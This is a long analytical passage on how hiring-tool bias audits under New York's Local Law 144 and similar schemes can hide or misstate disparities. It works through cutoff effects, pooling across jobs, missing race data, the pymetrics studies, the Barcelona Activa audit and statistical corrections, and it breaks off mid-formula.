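In September 2022, the department first proposed auditing scoring tools by dividing each group's average score by the highest group's average. This ratio depends on the scale. If two groups average 70 and 60 points, the ratio is 0.86. If the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the averages become 170 and 160 and the ratio rises to 0.94, although the ranking of applicants hasn't changed. That December, the department replaced each group's average score with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. Adding 100 points to every score doesn't change that share.

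The median measure gives the impact ratio that would result if the employer advanced exactly half of the applicants, which most employers don't do. When hundreds of people apply for one job, the employer may interview only the top few percent, and a modest gap at the median can be much wider at that higher cutoff.

Suppose a tool scores two groups of equal size. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations above group B's, which statisticians usually call a small difference. The overall median is halfway between the two averages, so it is 0.1 standard deviations below A's average and 0.1 above B's. About 54% of A and 46% of B exceed it, and the impact ratio is

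0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85.

Now suppose the employer advances only the top 5% of all applicants. The cutoff is about 1.65 standard deviations above the overall median, or 1.55 above A's average and 1.75 above B's. About 6.0% of A and 4.0% of B pass, a ratio of 0.66. The table shows the result for several cutoffs, with 10,000 applicants in each group.

| Applicants the employer advances | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
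|---|---|---|---|
| Top 95% | 9,602 | 9,398 | 0.98 |
| Top 50% (the audit's measure) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top 20% | 2,279 | 1,721 | 0.76 |
| Top 5% | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |
| Top 1% | 126 | 74 | 0.59 |

Every row uses the same scores with a different cutoff. A tool with a gap of 0.28 standard deviations would have a ratio of 0.8 at the median, which would look acceptable under the four-fifths rule. With a cutoff at the top 5%, its ratio would be about 0.56. For an employer that rejects only the weakest few applicants, the median measure makes the disparity look larger than it is.

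The groups can also have the same median score but pass at very different rates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which both groups average 50 points but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviation is 8 points for the first group and 12 for the second, the audit's ratio is 1. But at a cutoff of 65, about 3% of the first group and 11% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.29. At a cutoff of 35, the first group would do slightly better. A tool might produce this pattern if it had less information about one group and gave most of that group's members a score near the middle.

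### Measures that use the whole range of scores

Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits. They propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff, from advancing everyone to advancing no one, and summarizing the results with one of two measures. AucDI is the average of the ratios, and PfDI is the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They tentatively use 0.8 as the pass mark for both measures but acknowledge that other marks are possible.

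For group B in the table, AucDI is about 0.84 and PfDI is about 0.68. AucDI looks acceptable because it is an average that includes many lenient cutoffs, at which almost everyone passes. PfDI indicates a possible problem because the ratio is below 0.8 whenever the employer advances fewer than about 32% of applicants.

Filippi's group also tried these measures on real data from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and advanced those who scored at least 50. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 77,460 candidates with known sex and ethnicity. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with those at the company's cutoff, once by sex and once by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons.

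In four of the 20, the two methods gave different results on whether some group's ratio was below 0.8. One difference was trivial, because the ratio for black candidates was 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the actual cutoff. Two were more serious. Candidates of two or more ethnicities had ratios of 0.85 and 0.88 at the median but 0.75 and 0.78 at the actual cutoff. In the fourth, the median gave a false warning, because Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.80 there but 0.91 at the actual cutoff. The original measure, the ratio of average scores, was above 0.8 for every group in all four cases.

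The new measures only partly solved the problem. AucDI missed both serious cases because it was above 0.8 in each. PfDI flagged both, but it also flagged a problem for the Asian candidates, who did well at the company's cutoff. That cutoff was close to the middle of the scores, so these data can't show how the measures perform for an employer that advances only the top few percent.

If the auditor knows the cutoff, it is best to calculate the ratio at that cutoff, as Filippi and colleagues recommend. Their measures are more useful when employers use different cutoffs or none. An auditor could also give more weight to the cutoffs that employers are likely to choose. For a tool that usually picks the top 10%, the ratios between 5% and 20% matter far more than those above 50%.

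### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations. Many reports cover several tools or jobs, so the researchers counted 116 separate audits. They copied the results into a common format and checked the copies against the originals.

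In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios probably reflect chance, because an audit can contain up to 23 ratios and many groups are small. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports, by Lucas Wright and others, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

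The researchers counted each table of results separately and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. All of these low results were in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the low results, a group of nonwhite applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group. The other 59% showed no clear trend. Scattered results like these could come from chance or from tools that disadvantage different groups in different jobs, and the audits don't contain enough detail to tell which.

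Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. One auditor apparently used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. This choice can make a tool look better. For example, if a very small group has a selection rate of 60% and the highest rate among larger groups is 50%, a group with a rate of 44% has a ratio of 0.73 by the city's definition and 0.88 by the auditor's.

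### Made-up scores and repeated results

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. The quality of the test data varied widely. Some auditors generated fake applicants' scores with a Python function that picks equally likely random numbers from a range. With enough fake applicants, about half of every group will be above the median and every ratio will be close to 1. A tool that marked down every woman would get the same result, because the auditor never used the tool's scores. Another set of test data had the same selection rate for every group.

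In the reports based on historical data, it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of hiring tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports appear to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pfizer and Burlington, for example, posted an identical table by sex in 2023. Gerchick and colleagues call these repeats "silent duplicates" because the reports don't explain them. They might be lawful, since the rule allows pooling, but an applicant at Burlington could easily mistake the figures for a description of Burlington's hiring. The repeats also mean that the 116 audits are not all independent, so the 53% figure gives extra weight to any result that several employers posted.

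The researchers also could not find the tool's date of first use for 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. For 62%, they could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. The law doesn't require the job title, but without it nobody can check whether the employer was selecting half of the applicants or one in a hundred.

Some auditors and vendors nonetheless drew confident conclusions, based on their own standards rather than the city's. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when it lacked the race or sex of the vast majority of people the tools had assessed. Gerchick's group found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point. Another auditor used only test data and displayed every result in green, meaning "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit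 apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

### How much missing data could matter

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, far more people were missing this information than had it recorded. Audits leave these people out of their ratios, even though the tools scored them and employers acted on the scores. If they differ from the applicants who gave their race and sex, the published ratios will be wrong.

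Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far wrong they could be. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown race. The researchers assume that all x belong to this group. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

They then divide both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed.

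For example, a tool selected 90 of 200 applicants known to be black, or 45%, and the most selected group's rate was 50%. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.90 for black applicants. The calculation leaves out another 100 applicants whose race is unknown. If they are all black and the tool rejected them all, the black selection rate is 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.60. If it selected them all instead, the rate is 190 ÷ 300, or 63%. Black applicants would then be the most selected group, and the other group's ratio would be 0.79. The published 0.90 is therefore compatible with a large disparity in either direction.

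In the audits with enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. In the example, if black applicants are 40% of those whose race is known, 40 of the 100 unknown applicants are black. The limits are now 90 ÷ 240 and 130 ÷ 240, which give ratios of 0.75 and 1.08. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8.

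Neither percentage estimates how many tools have an adverse impact. The first calculation assumes that everyone of unknown race belongs to one group, then makes the same assumption about the next group. The same 100 people cannot all be black and all be Asian, so the lower limits cannot all be true together. Each limit also requires the tool to have made the same decision about every applicant of unknown race, which is very unlikely if it selects about half of the applicants whose race is known. The milder assumption has this second problem too, because it still allows for the tool having rejected all 40 of the unknown applicants assumed to be black.

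Gerchick and colleagues call their limits "demonstrative" and acknowledge that the first assumption is unlikely to hold. They preferred it partly for its simplicity and because research on how employers collect demographic data suggested that the milder assumption was also unrealistic. People who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it. The limits show that the reported ratios alone cannot rule out a serious disparity, but not how likely one is.

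An auditor could narrow the range by using the employer's records of the tool's decisions about the 100 applicants of unknown race. Suppose the tool selected 45 of them and rejected 55. The rate for black applicants would be lowest if all 55 rejected applicants were black and none of the 45 selected were. It would then be 90 ÷ 255, or 35%, and with the best group's rate still fixed at 50%, the ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.60. If instead the 45 were black and the 55 were not, the rate would be 135 ÷ 245, or 55%, and the ratio would be 1.10. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants as well as their number, which is all the current rule requires.

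### How auditors would change the data rules

Some of the proposals for better data come from companies that sell these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, a paper about building compliance software at the auditing company Eticas, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) propose restricting audits to historical data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. They suspected from the racial make-up of applicants in some published audits that the data came from elsewhere. Some newer audits may also reuse old data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 audits appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 audits they replaced.

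Recent local data would be more relevant but scarcer. A small employer might have a few dozen New York applicants in a year, so its ratios would vary widely by chance. Auditors could then use test data more often, unless the city also tightened the rules for using it. Auditors could avoid part of this trade-off by publishing the New York figures beside the pooled ones.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would also abolish the 2% exclusion, because it removes groups that the law is supposed to protect. In the 2020 census figures they cite, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women were 0.02% of the city's population, and women of two or more races were 1.8%. If a tool's applicants matched the city's population, an auditor could leave out six of the 14 combined groups. Including every group would produce some meaningless ratios based on two or three people. A minimum number of applicants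 would probably work better than a percentage, because auditors could no longer leave a group of 1,900 people out of a large pooled audit.

Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores and to explain how they combined or filtered the data. They also want the law to set guidelines for reaching an overall conclusion, so that auditors cannot define "passed" for themselves. Auditors would also need better access to the tool.

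An auditor who sees only the records a client has prepared has little protection against a dishonest client. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the companies that come to them are committed to compliance, but still propose that regulators pick a small percentage of audited systems for a full inspection. The inspectors would run each system with its developers and the original auditor, check that it produces the scores in the audit, and change applicants' characteristics to see whether the scores change.

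## How combining jobs and hiring stages hides disparities

An audit can produce the wrong result even when every count is correct if the auditor combines jobs that should be separate. Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs. Job X is hard to get and attracts mostly group A, while job Y is easier to get and attracts mostly group B.

| Job | Group A advanced | Group A's rate | Group B advanced | Group B's rate | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
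|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 240 of 800 | 30% | 40 of 200 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Y | 160 of 200 | 80% | 480 of 800 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Both | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 520 of 1,000 | 52% | 1.30 |

Group B has a lower selection rate than group A in both jobs, with an impact ratio below 0.8 in each. But when the auditor combines the jobs, group B's selection rate is 52% and group A's is 40%. Group A's impact ratio is then 0.77, so the auditor reports possible adverse impact against group A instead of group B.

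Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each group's overall rate is an average of its rates in the two jobs, weighted by where its members applied:

Group A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%

Group B: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%

Group B has the higher overall advancement rate only because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to advance in. If both groups had split their applications evenly between the jobs, 55% of group A and 40% of group B would have advanced, a ratio of 0.73.

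A total can also hide a disparity without reversing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. A total can also hide a large disparity in one job if the other jobs treat both groups equally. Suppose an employer has ten jobs, each with 100 applicants from each group. Nine of them advance half of both groups, and the tenth advances 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.94 for all ten jobs together but 0.40 for the tenth, and equal rates in the other nine don't help the people from group B who applied for that one.

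### How pymetrics built and tested its models

Between 2020 and 2026, pymetrics and two groups of academics examined whether the company's screening models were biased. They reached different conclusions, largely because they analyzed the models' results at different levels of aggregation.

People who apply through pymetrics play at least 12 online games adapted from psychology experiments. Nobody wins or loses. The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how pymetrics turned this play into a hiring model, using three sets of players:

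- The "in group" was made up of the client's own staff, usually 50 to 100 people who performed well in the job.
- The "out group" was a sample of earlier players who resembled the likely applicants.
- The "bias group" was a set of earlier players who had given their sex and race, usually more than 10,000 people, with each group equally represented.

The model learned to tell the in group from the out group, without using race or sex as an input. The company's data scientists then tested it on the bias group and searched for the combination of game measurements that predicted well with the smallest gaps between groups. The company allowed a model to be used only if the lowest group's pass rate was at least 0.8 times the highest group's. The model had to meet this mark at two cutoffs, one that half of players passed and one that only the top 30% did. If no model qualified, pymetrics could ask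 the client to choose different staff as examples.

The bias group was a broad mix of past players. A model that treated them evenly might still produce a large gap among applicants for a particular job in a particular city. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) acknowledged that the applicant pool can strongly affect results and said it therefore checked its models frequently once they were in use.

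### The audit that pymetrics paid for

In 2020, pymetrics paid Northeastern University to audit this process. Wilson and colleagues read the source code and the working files for seven finished models, although they had the underlying data for only one. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by manipulating data about a client's staff, but failed. The software did not stop employees from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

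The auditors also noticed that the amount of missing game data differed between racial groups. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value, which could have distorted the bias check. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the ratios hardly changed at the cutoffs pymetrics used.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concludes that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to several limits. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Most importantly, they did not audit the company's yearly checks on models in use, so they had no results for the real applicants to any job. On paper, pymetrics had already accepted that the job was the right level for the test. Under its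 written procedure for testing trained models for adverse impact before release, which the report quotes, staff select the data for one position and location, calculate the ratios, and repeat the steps for every other combination.

The auditors worried about how taking money from pymetrics would look. They considered working unpaid, but thought this would set a precedent that only well-funded academics could follow, and would exploit the graduate students involved. They settled on a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before seeing the findings. They published the contract and the budget, kept their tests secret from the company, and could publish any problem they found after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix it.

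There were still some reasons to doubt the audit. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although according to a note they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. At the company's request, the auditors removed the section on model training from the public version of the full report. Bommasani and colleagues later described the work as a "pymetrics-funded study".

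The safeguards made it harder for pymetrics to buy a favorable result, but the company still had a say in what the auditors examined. Descriptions of the audit could also easily leave out its limits. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, the chief executive, Frida Polli, said the company had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests didn't produce a disparate impact. The team had checked something narrower, the procedure for building models.

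Researchers at pymetrics analyzed 60 models that had screened about 400,000 real applicants for 26 employers. On average, black applicants' selection rate was 0.93 of white applicants' rate, well above the 0.8 pass mark. But the ratio varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a normal distribution, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8, which the average doesn't show.

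### The same vendor, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues argue that using aggregate results like these is an improper, or at least incomplete, way to apply the federal guidance, which concerns an employer filling a job. They obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records contain the model's recommendation for each application but not the employer's final decision. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position had about 2,400 applications, too many for a recruiter to read.

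The researchers first pooled all the data, and their result agreed with the company's. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of black applicants. Dividing the black rate by the white rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers also averaged the impact ratios across positions and got 0.84 for black applicants, still above 0.8.

They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test showed a statistically significant gap. The table shows the results before and after correcting for the large number of tests.

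| Group | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications at those positions (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

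About 31% of black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. The 26% figure in much of the coverage is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary gives it as a share of applicants.

If the models had recommended black applicants at these 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Those extra recommendations would have raised the overall rate for black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, which is above the white rate, so the shortfall at these positions was larger than the pooled gap between black and white applicants.

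Even grouping similar jobs hid most of these disparities. In management, for example, black applicants had an average ratio of 0.87, but 5 of the 34 positions tested showed adverse impact against them. In computer and mathematical jobs, their average was 0.81, and 8 of 48 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with averages below 0.8, at 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

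Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. But 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against black women, and the equivalent figure for black men was 35%. These percentages are higher than the 26% for black applicants as a whole partly because the researchers compared each combined group with the most successful of eight groups instead of four.

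Nobody has established why models that passed a bias check before release failed it in use. The mix of applicants is a likely reason, because pymetrics had 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so one model often screened for several positions with different applicants. The way developers search for a fair model may also have contributed. When they try many versions and keep those that reach 0.8 on one set of players, some will have done so partly by luck and will do worse on new people.

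### Correcting for hundreds of tests

If a perfectly fair tool screened for 772 positions, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still find significant gaps at about 39 of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor flags. The procedure has four steps:

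1. For each of the m positions, calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ m.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and flag that position and every position ranked before it.

Suppose an auditor tests five positions and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three positions. Without the correction, the auditor would also have flagged the fourth, because 0.045 is below 0.05.

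With hundreds of positions, the correction makes the test much stricter. If 100 of 772 positions pass, the weakest of them has a p-value of at most 0.0065, which corresponds to a z of about 2.7 instead of 1.96. The benefit is fewer false alarms, perhaps four among the 82 positions found to have adverse impact against black applicants. That estimate is rough, partly because each comparison is with the group selected at the highest rate for the position, and that group's lead may be partly due to chance.

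Noise from small samples cannot easily explain the difference between the results for black and Hispanic applicants. The data contain about 155,000 applications from black applicants and 133,000 from Hispanic applicants, and the researchers tested a similar number of positions for each group, so chance should have produced similar numbers of flags. But after the correction, 82 positions showed adverse impact against black applicants and only 6 against Hispanic applicants.

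Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement as those of the stricter test, because the EEOC can choose to investigate individual employers with suspicious positions. An investigator who already has one job in mind doesn't need to correct for testing the other 771.

### Small positions and missing race data

The researchers followed the EEOC's guidance and left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants of known race, so they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against black applicants. The 82 positions that showed adverse impact are 10.6% of those tested but only 4.7% of the total. Most of the remaining positions were not tested, so whether they were fair is unknown.

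A test on thirty applicants can also miss a large disparity. If a model recommends 12 of 20 white and 3 of 10 black applicants, the ratio is 0.5 but z is only about 1.5, so the position counts as having no adverse impact. Positions with more applicants are much easier to flag. The 82 positions had an average of 488 black applications each, compared with at most about 170 at the other positions tested. This helps explain how a tenth of the positions had a quarter of the applications.

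Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the amount of adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. That expectation is reasonable for the totals, but as in the New York audits, the missing data could make the ratio at a particular position too high or too low.

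Wilson and colleagues describe an internal pymetrics study that gives some evidence on who answers demographic questions. It compared pymetrics' own survey with the records of four clients, covering about 40,000 people. People were more willing to give their race and sex to pymetrics than to the employer, and the pattern was similar across demographic groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the study cannot show whether people who told neither differed from those who answered.

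The results also have limited legal meaning. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave none, and the most common city was London, so many of the positions may be outside Title VII. Even for American jobs, showing adverse impact is only the first step of a case. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked good workers, or whether another model would have done so with a smaller disparity.

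### The vendor's response

Harver, which owns pymetrics, has not publicly answered the study. It did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), and the radio program Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. Under the data agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper before publication and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not change or block the findings. It could also have had the researchers record any efforts to fix the problems, but the paper mentions none.

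The company has continued to commission audits. Paramount, a media company, posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which BABL AI completed six months after the researchers' data end. The audit and the researchers' data therefore cover different periods, and the later models may have been better. In its public summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics says that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An impact ratio cannot ensure legal compliance, and New York's rules allow an auditor to pool jobs and employers.

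Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to exemplify best practice because it published its audits. She thought buyers probably took such audits at face value. Bana advised employers to find out whom the tool rejects for each job and, ideally, to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage to see how they do. That would also help test whether the scores predict anything, since pymetrics' clients otherwise can't see how rejected applicants would have done.

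### Applicants whom every model rejects

Testing each job separately doesn't show what happens to one person who applies for several. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a second application within that time was judged on the same results. In some cases the same model also scored both applications, because 42 models served more than one employer.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected by all ten. In an earlier field experiment with 83,000 invented applications, which did not all go through one vendor, rejections were no more concentrated than chance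 would predict.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a sample of its past applicants and obtained results for 939 people, each of whom would have passed at least 52 models. But most people apply for a limited range of jobs. A person who applied only within the range that similar applicants had tried would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

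Some of this overlap could be justified, since a weak candidate for one job may be a weak candidate for the next. Without data on performance, the researchers couldn't distinguish weak candidates from good ones whom the games scored too low. Either way, an impact ratio would not reveal the overlap. If the same 40% of every racial group failed every model, all the ratios would be 1.

### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists in Barcelona

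Auditors can also miss a disparity when they combine the stages of hiring. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an agency, which shortlists 100 of the men and 79 of the women. Employers then hire 20 men and 19 women from the shortlist. The ratio of the women's success rate to the men's is 0.79 for shortlisting, but 0.95 for the whole process from application to hiring. An auditor who looked only at the final result would miss that the agency shortlisted 21 fewer women than men.

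Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found something similar at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. It followed a process with seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
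4. The analyst searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That is a hiring ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated them by salary and hours:

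| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for higher-paid jobs. Some of the difference arose during matching, before shortlisting. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for vacancies matched with women and €17,639 for those matched with men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. A shortlisting ratio only compares candidates who have already been matched with vacancies, so it cannot detect this gap.

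Ratios also cannot detect people who are absent from the data. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force, but none appeared in the records. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

The causes of these gaps are much less clear than the gaps themselves. TalentClue would not disclose how it matches or ranks candidates. It lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between the men and women matched with these vacancies. Sex was missing from 24% of records. The salary figures probably leave out many more records, because men's shortlisting rate was 11.9% overall but below 10% in every salary band. The reassuring hiring figures may also be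 incomplete, because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends an employer a shortlist.

The ratio of 0.786 is also an average over five years. Across all jobs, the gap in shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The ratio for all jobs therefore rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87. The mid-salary ratio may likewise have been well below 0.786 at the start and above 0.8 by the end.

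Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared this system is probably too strong. The New York calculation uses the tool's own selections or scores, which in Barcelona would be closer to the shortlist than to the final hiring decision. An auditor who calculated the shortlisting ratio in 2017 would probably have found it below 0.8, even with all jobs combined. By 2022, the ratio would have looked acceptable, and the combined calculation would never have shown which jobs had the gap.

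### Do finer slices produce false alarms?

Vendors and employers can fairly object that anyone who divides the data often enough will find a disparity somewhere. The employers in the pymetrics study had about 11 positions each. If all 11 used a fair tool and an auditor compared two groups at each position, the chance of at least one gap that was statistically significant at the 5% level would be about 43%. Dividing the data further by age, salary and contract type would raise that chance. An auditor who chooses how to divide the data after seeing the results can make almost any tool look biased, and choosing how to pool the data can often make a tool look fair.

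The objection is weaker against these two studies. Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with enough data and corrected for the number of tests. Galdón-Clavell did not report such a correction, but chance alone would produce gaps as large as the mid-salary and full-time ones less than once in a thousand times. Those gaps would remain significant even after a crude correction for 50 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.001 (0.05 ÷ 50). Some of the audit's other findings are less certain. The low shortlisting rate for non-binary candidates, for example, is based on 285 records, and Galdón-Clavell describes it as indicative only.

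However, corrections make real disparities harder to detect, especially in jobs with few applicants, where tests already miss most of them. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the slices in advance and by rechecking any job with a suspicious gap using the next year's applicants. A gap that arose by chance will usually shrink, while a real one should persist.

They can also combine the evidence from many jobs without combining the applicants. For each job, the auditor calculates how many people from group B would have advanced at the job's overall rate, and then adds up the shortfalls. In the example of jobs X and Y, the tool advanced 28% of all applicants for job X. At that rate, 56 people from group B would have advanced instead of 40, a shortfall of 16. For job Y the overall rate was 64%, so the expected number was 512 and the shortfall was 32. The total shortfall is 48 people,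 and its standard error is about 8.3, so

z = 48 ÷ 8.3 = 5.8.

Statisticians call this the Mantel–Haenszel test. It finds the disparity that the pooled rates reversed. As a single test, it needs no correction for the number of jobs, and it can detect a consistent pattern across dozens of jobs that are each too small to test alone. But if a tool favors black applicants for warehouse jobs and penalizes them for finance jobs, the shortfalls can add up to zero, so the auditor also has to check each job separately.

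## Tests built to be passed and tests built to find failures

Even an audit that checks every job separately can pass a tool that measures nothing. A résumé screener could ignore the résumé, give each applicant a random number from 0 to 100 and advance everyone who gets more than 50. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, about half of each group would advance, and the chance of an impact ratio below 0.8 would be less than one in a million.

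The audit result is correct, because the tool does treat men and women alike. But an employer who took the pass as a sign of quality would be hiring at random. McCormack and Schwarz point out in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a New York Civil Liberties Union commentary, that audits under Local Law 144 don't evaluate whether tools work as advertised. The kind of validation in the Uniform Guidelines would show that the random screener doesn't work, because high scorers would do the job no better than low scorers.

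### What makes a test severe

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), calls a result like this "bad evidence, no test". The data fit a claim, but the method would almost certainly have produced that fit even if the claim were false. Here, the audit would have passed the screener whether or not it picks good warehouse supervisors.

In a later paper, Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a claim:

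1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, it probably would not have passed the test so well.

A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in Mayo's view never defined it adequately. A severe test requires both a sincere effort to find flaws and a method capable of finding them.

How severe an audit is depends on the claim it is used to test. The random screener's pass is no evidence that its scores mean anything, but it is good evidence that the screener advances men and women at similar rates, because a gap large enough to matter would probably have shown up among 2,000 applicants.

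### How many applicants a test needs

For a claim about selection rates, statistical power turns the second condition into a number. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of applicants and the threshold for significance. For the z-test at the 5% level, the number of applicants needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

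n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates and p is their average. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the point on the normal curve with 80% of the area below it. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, then

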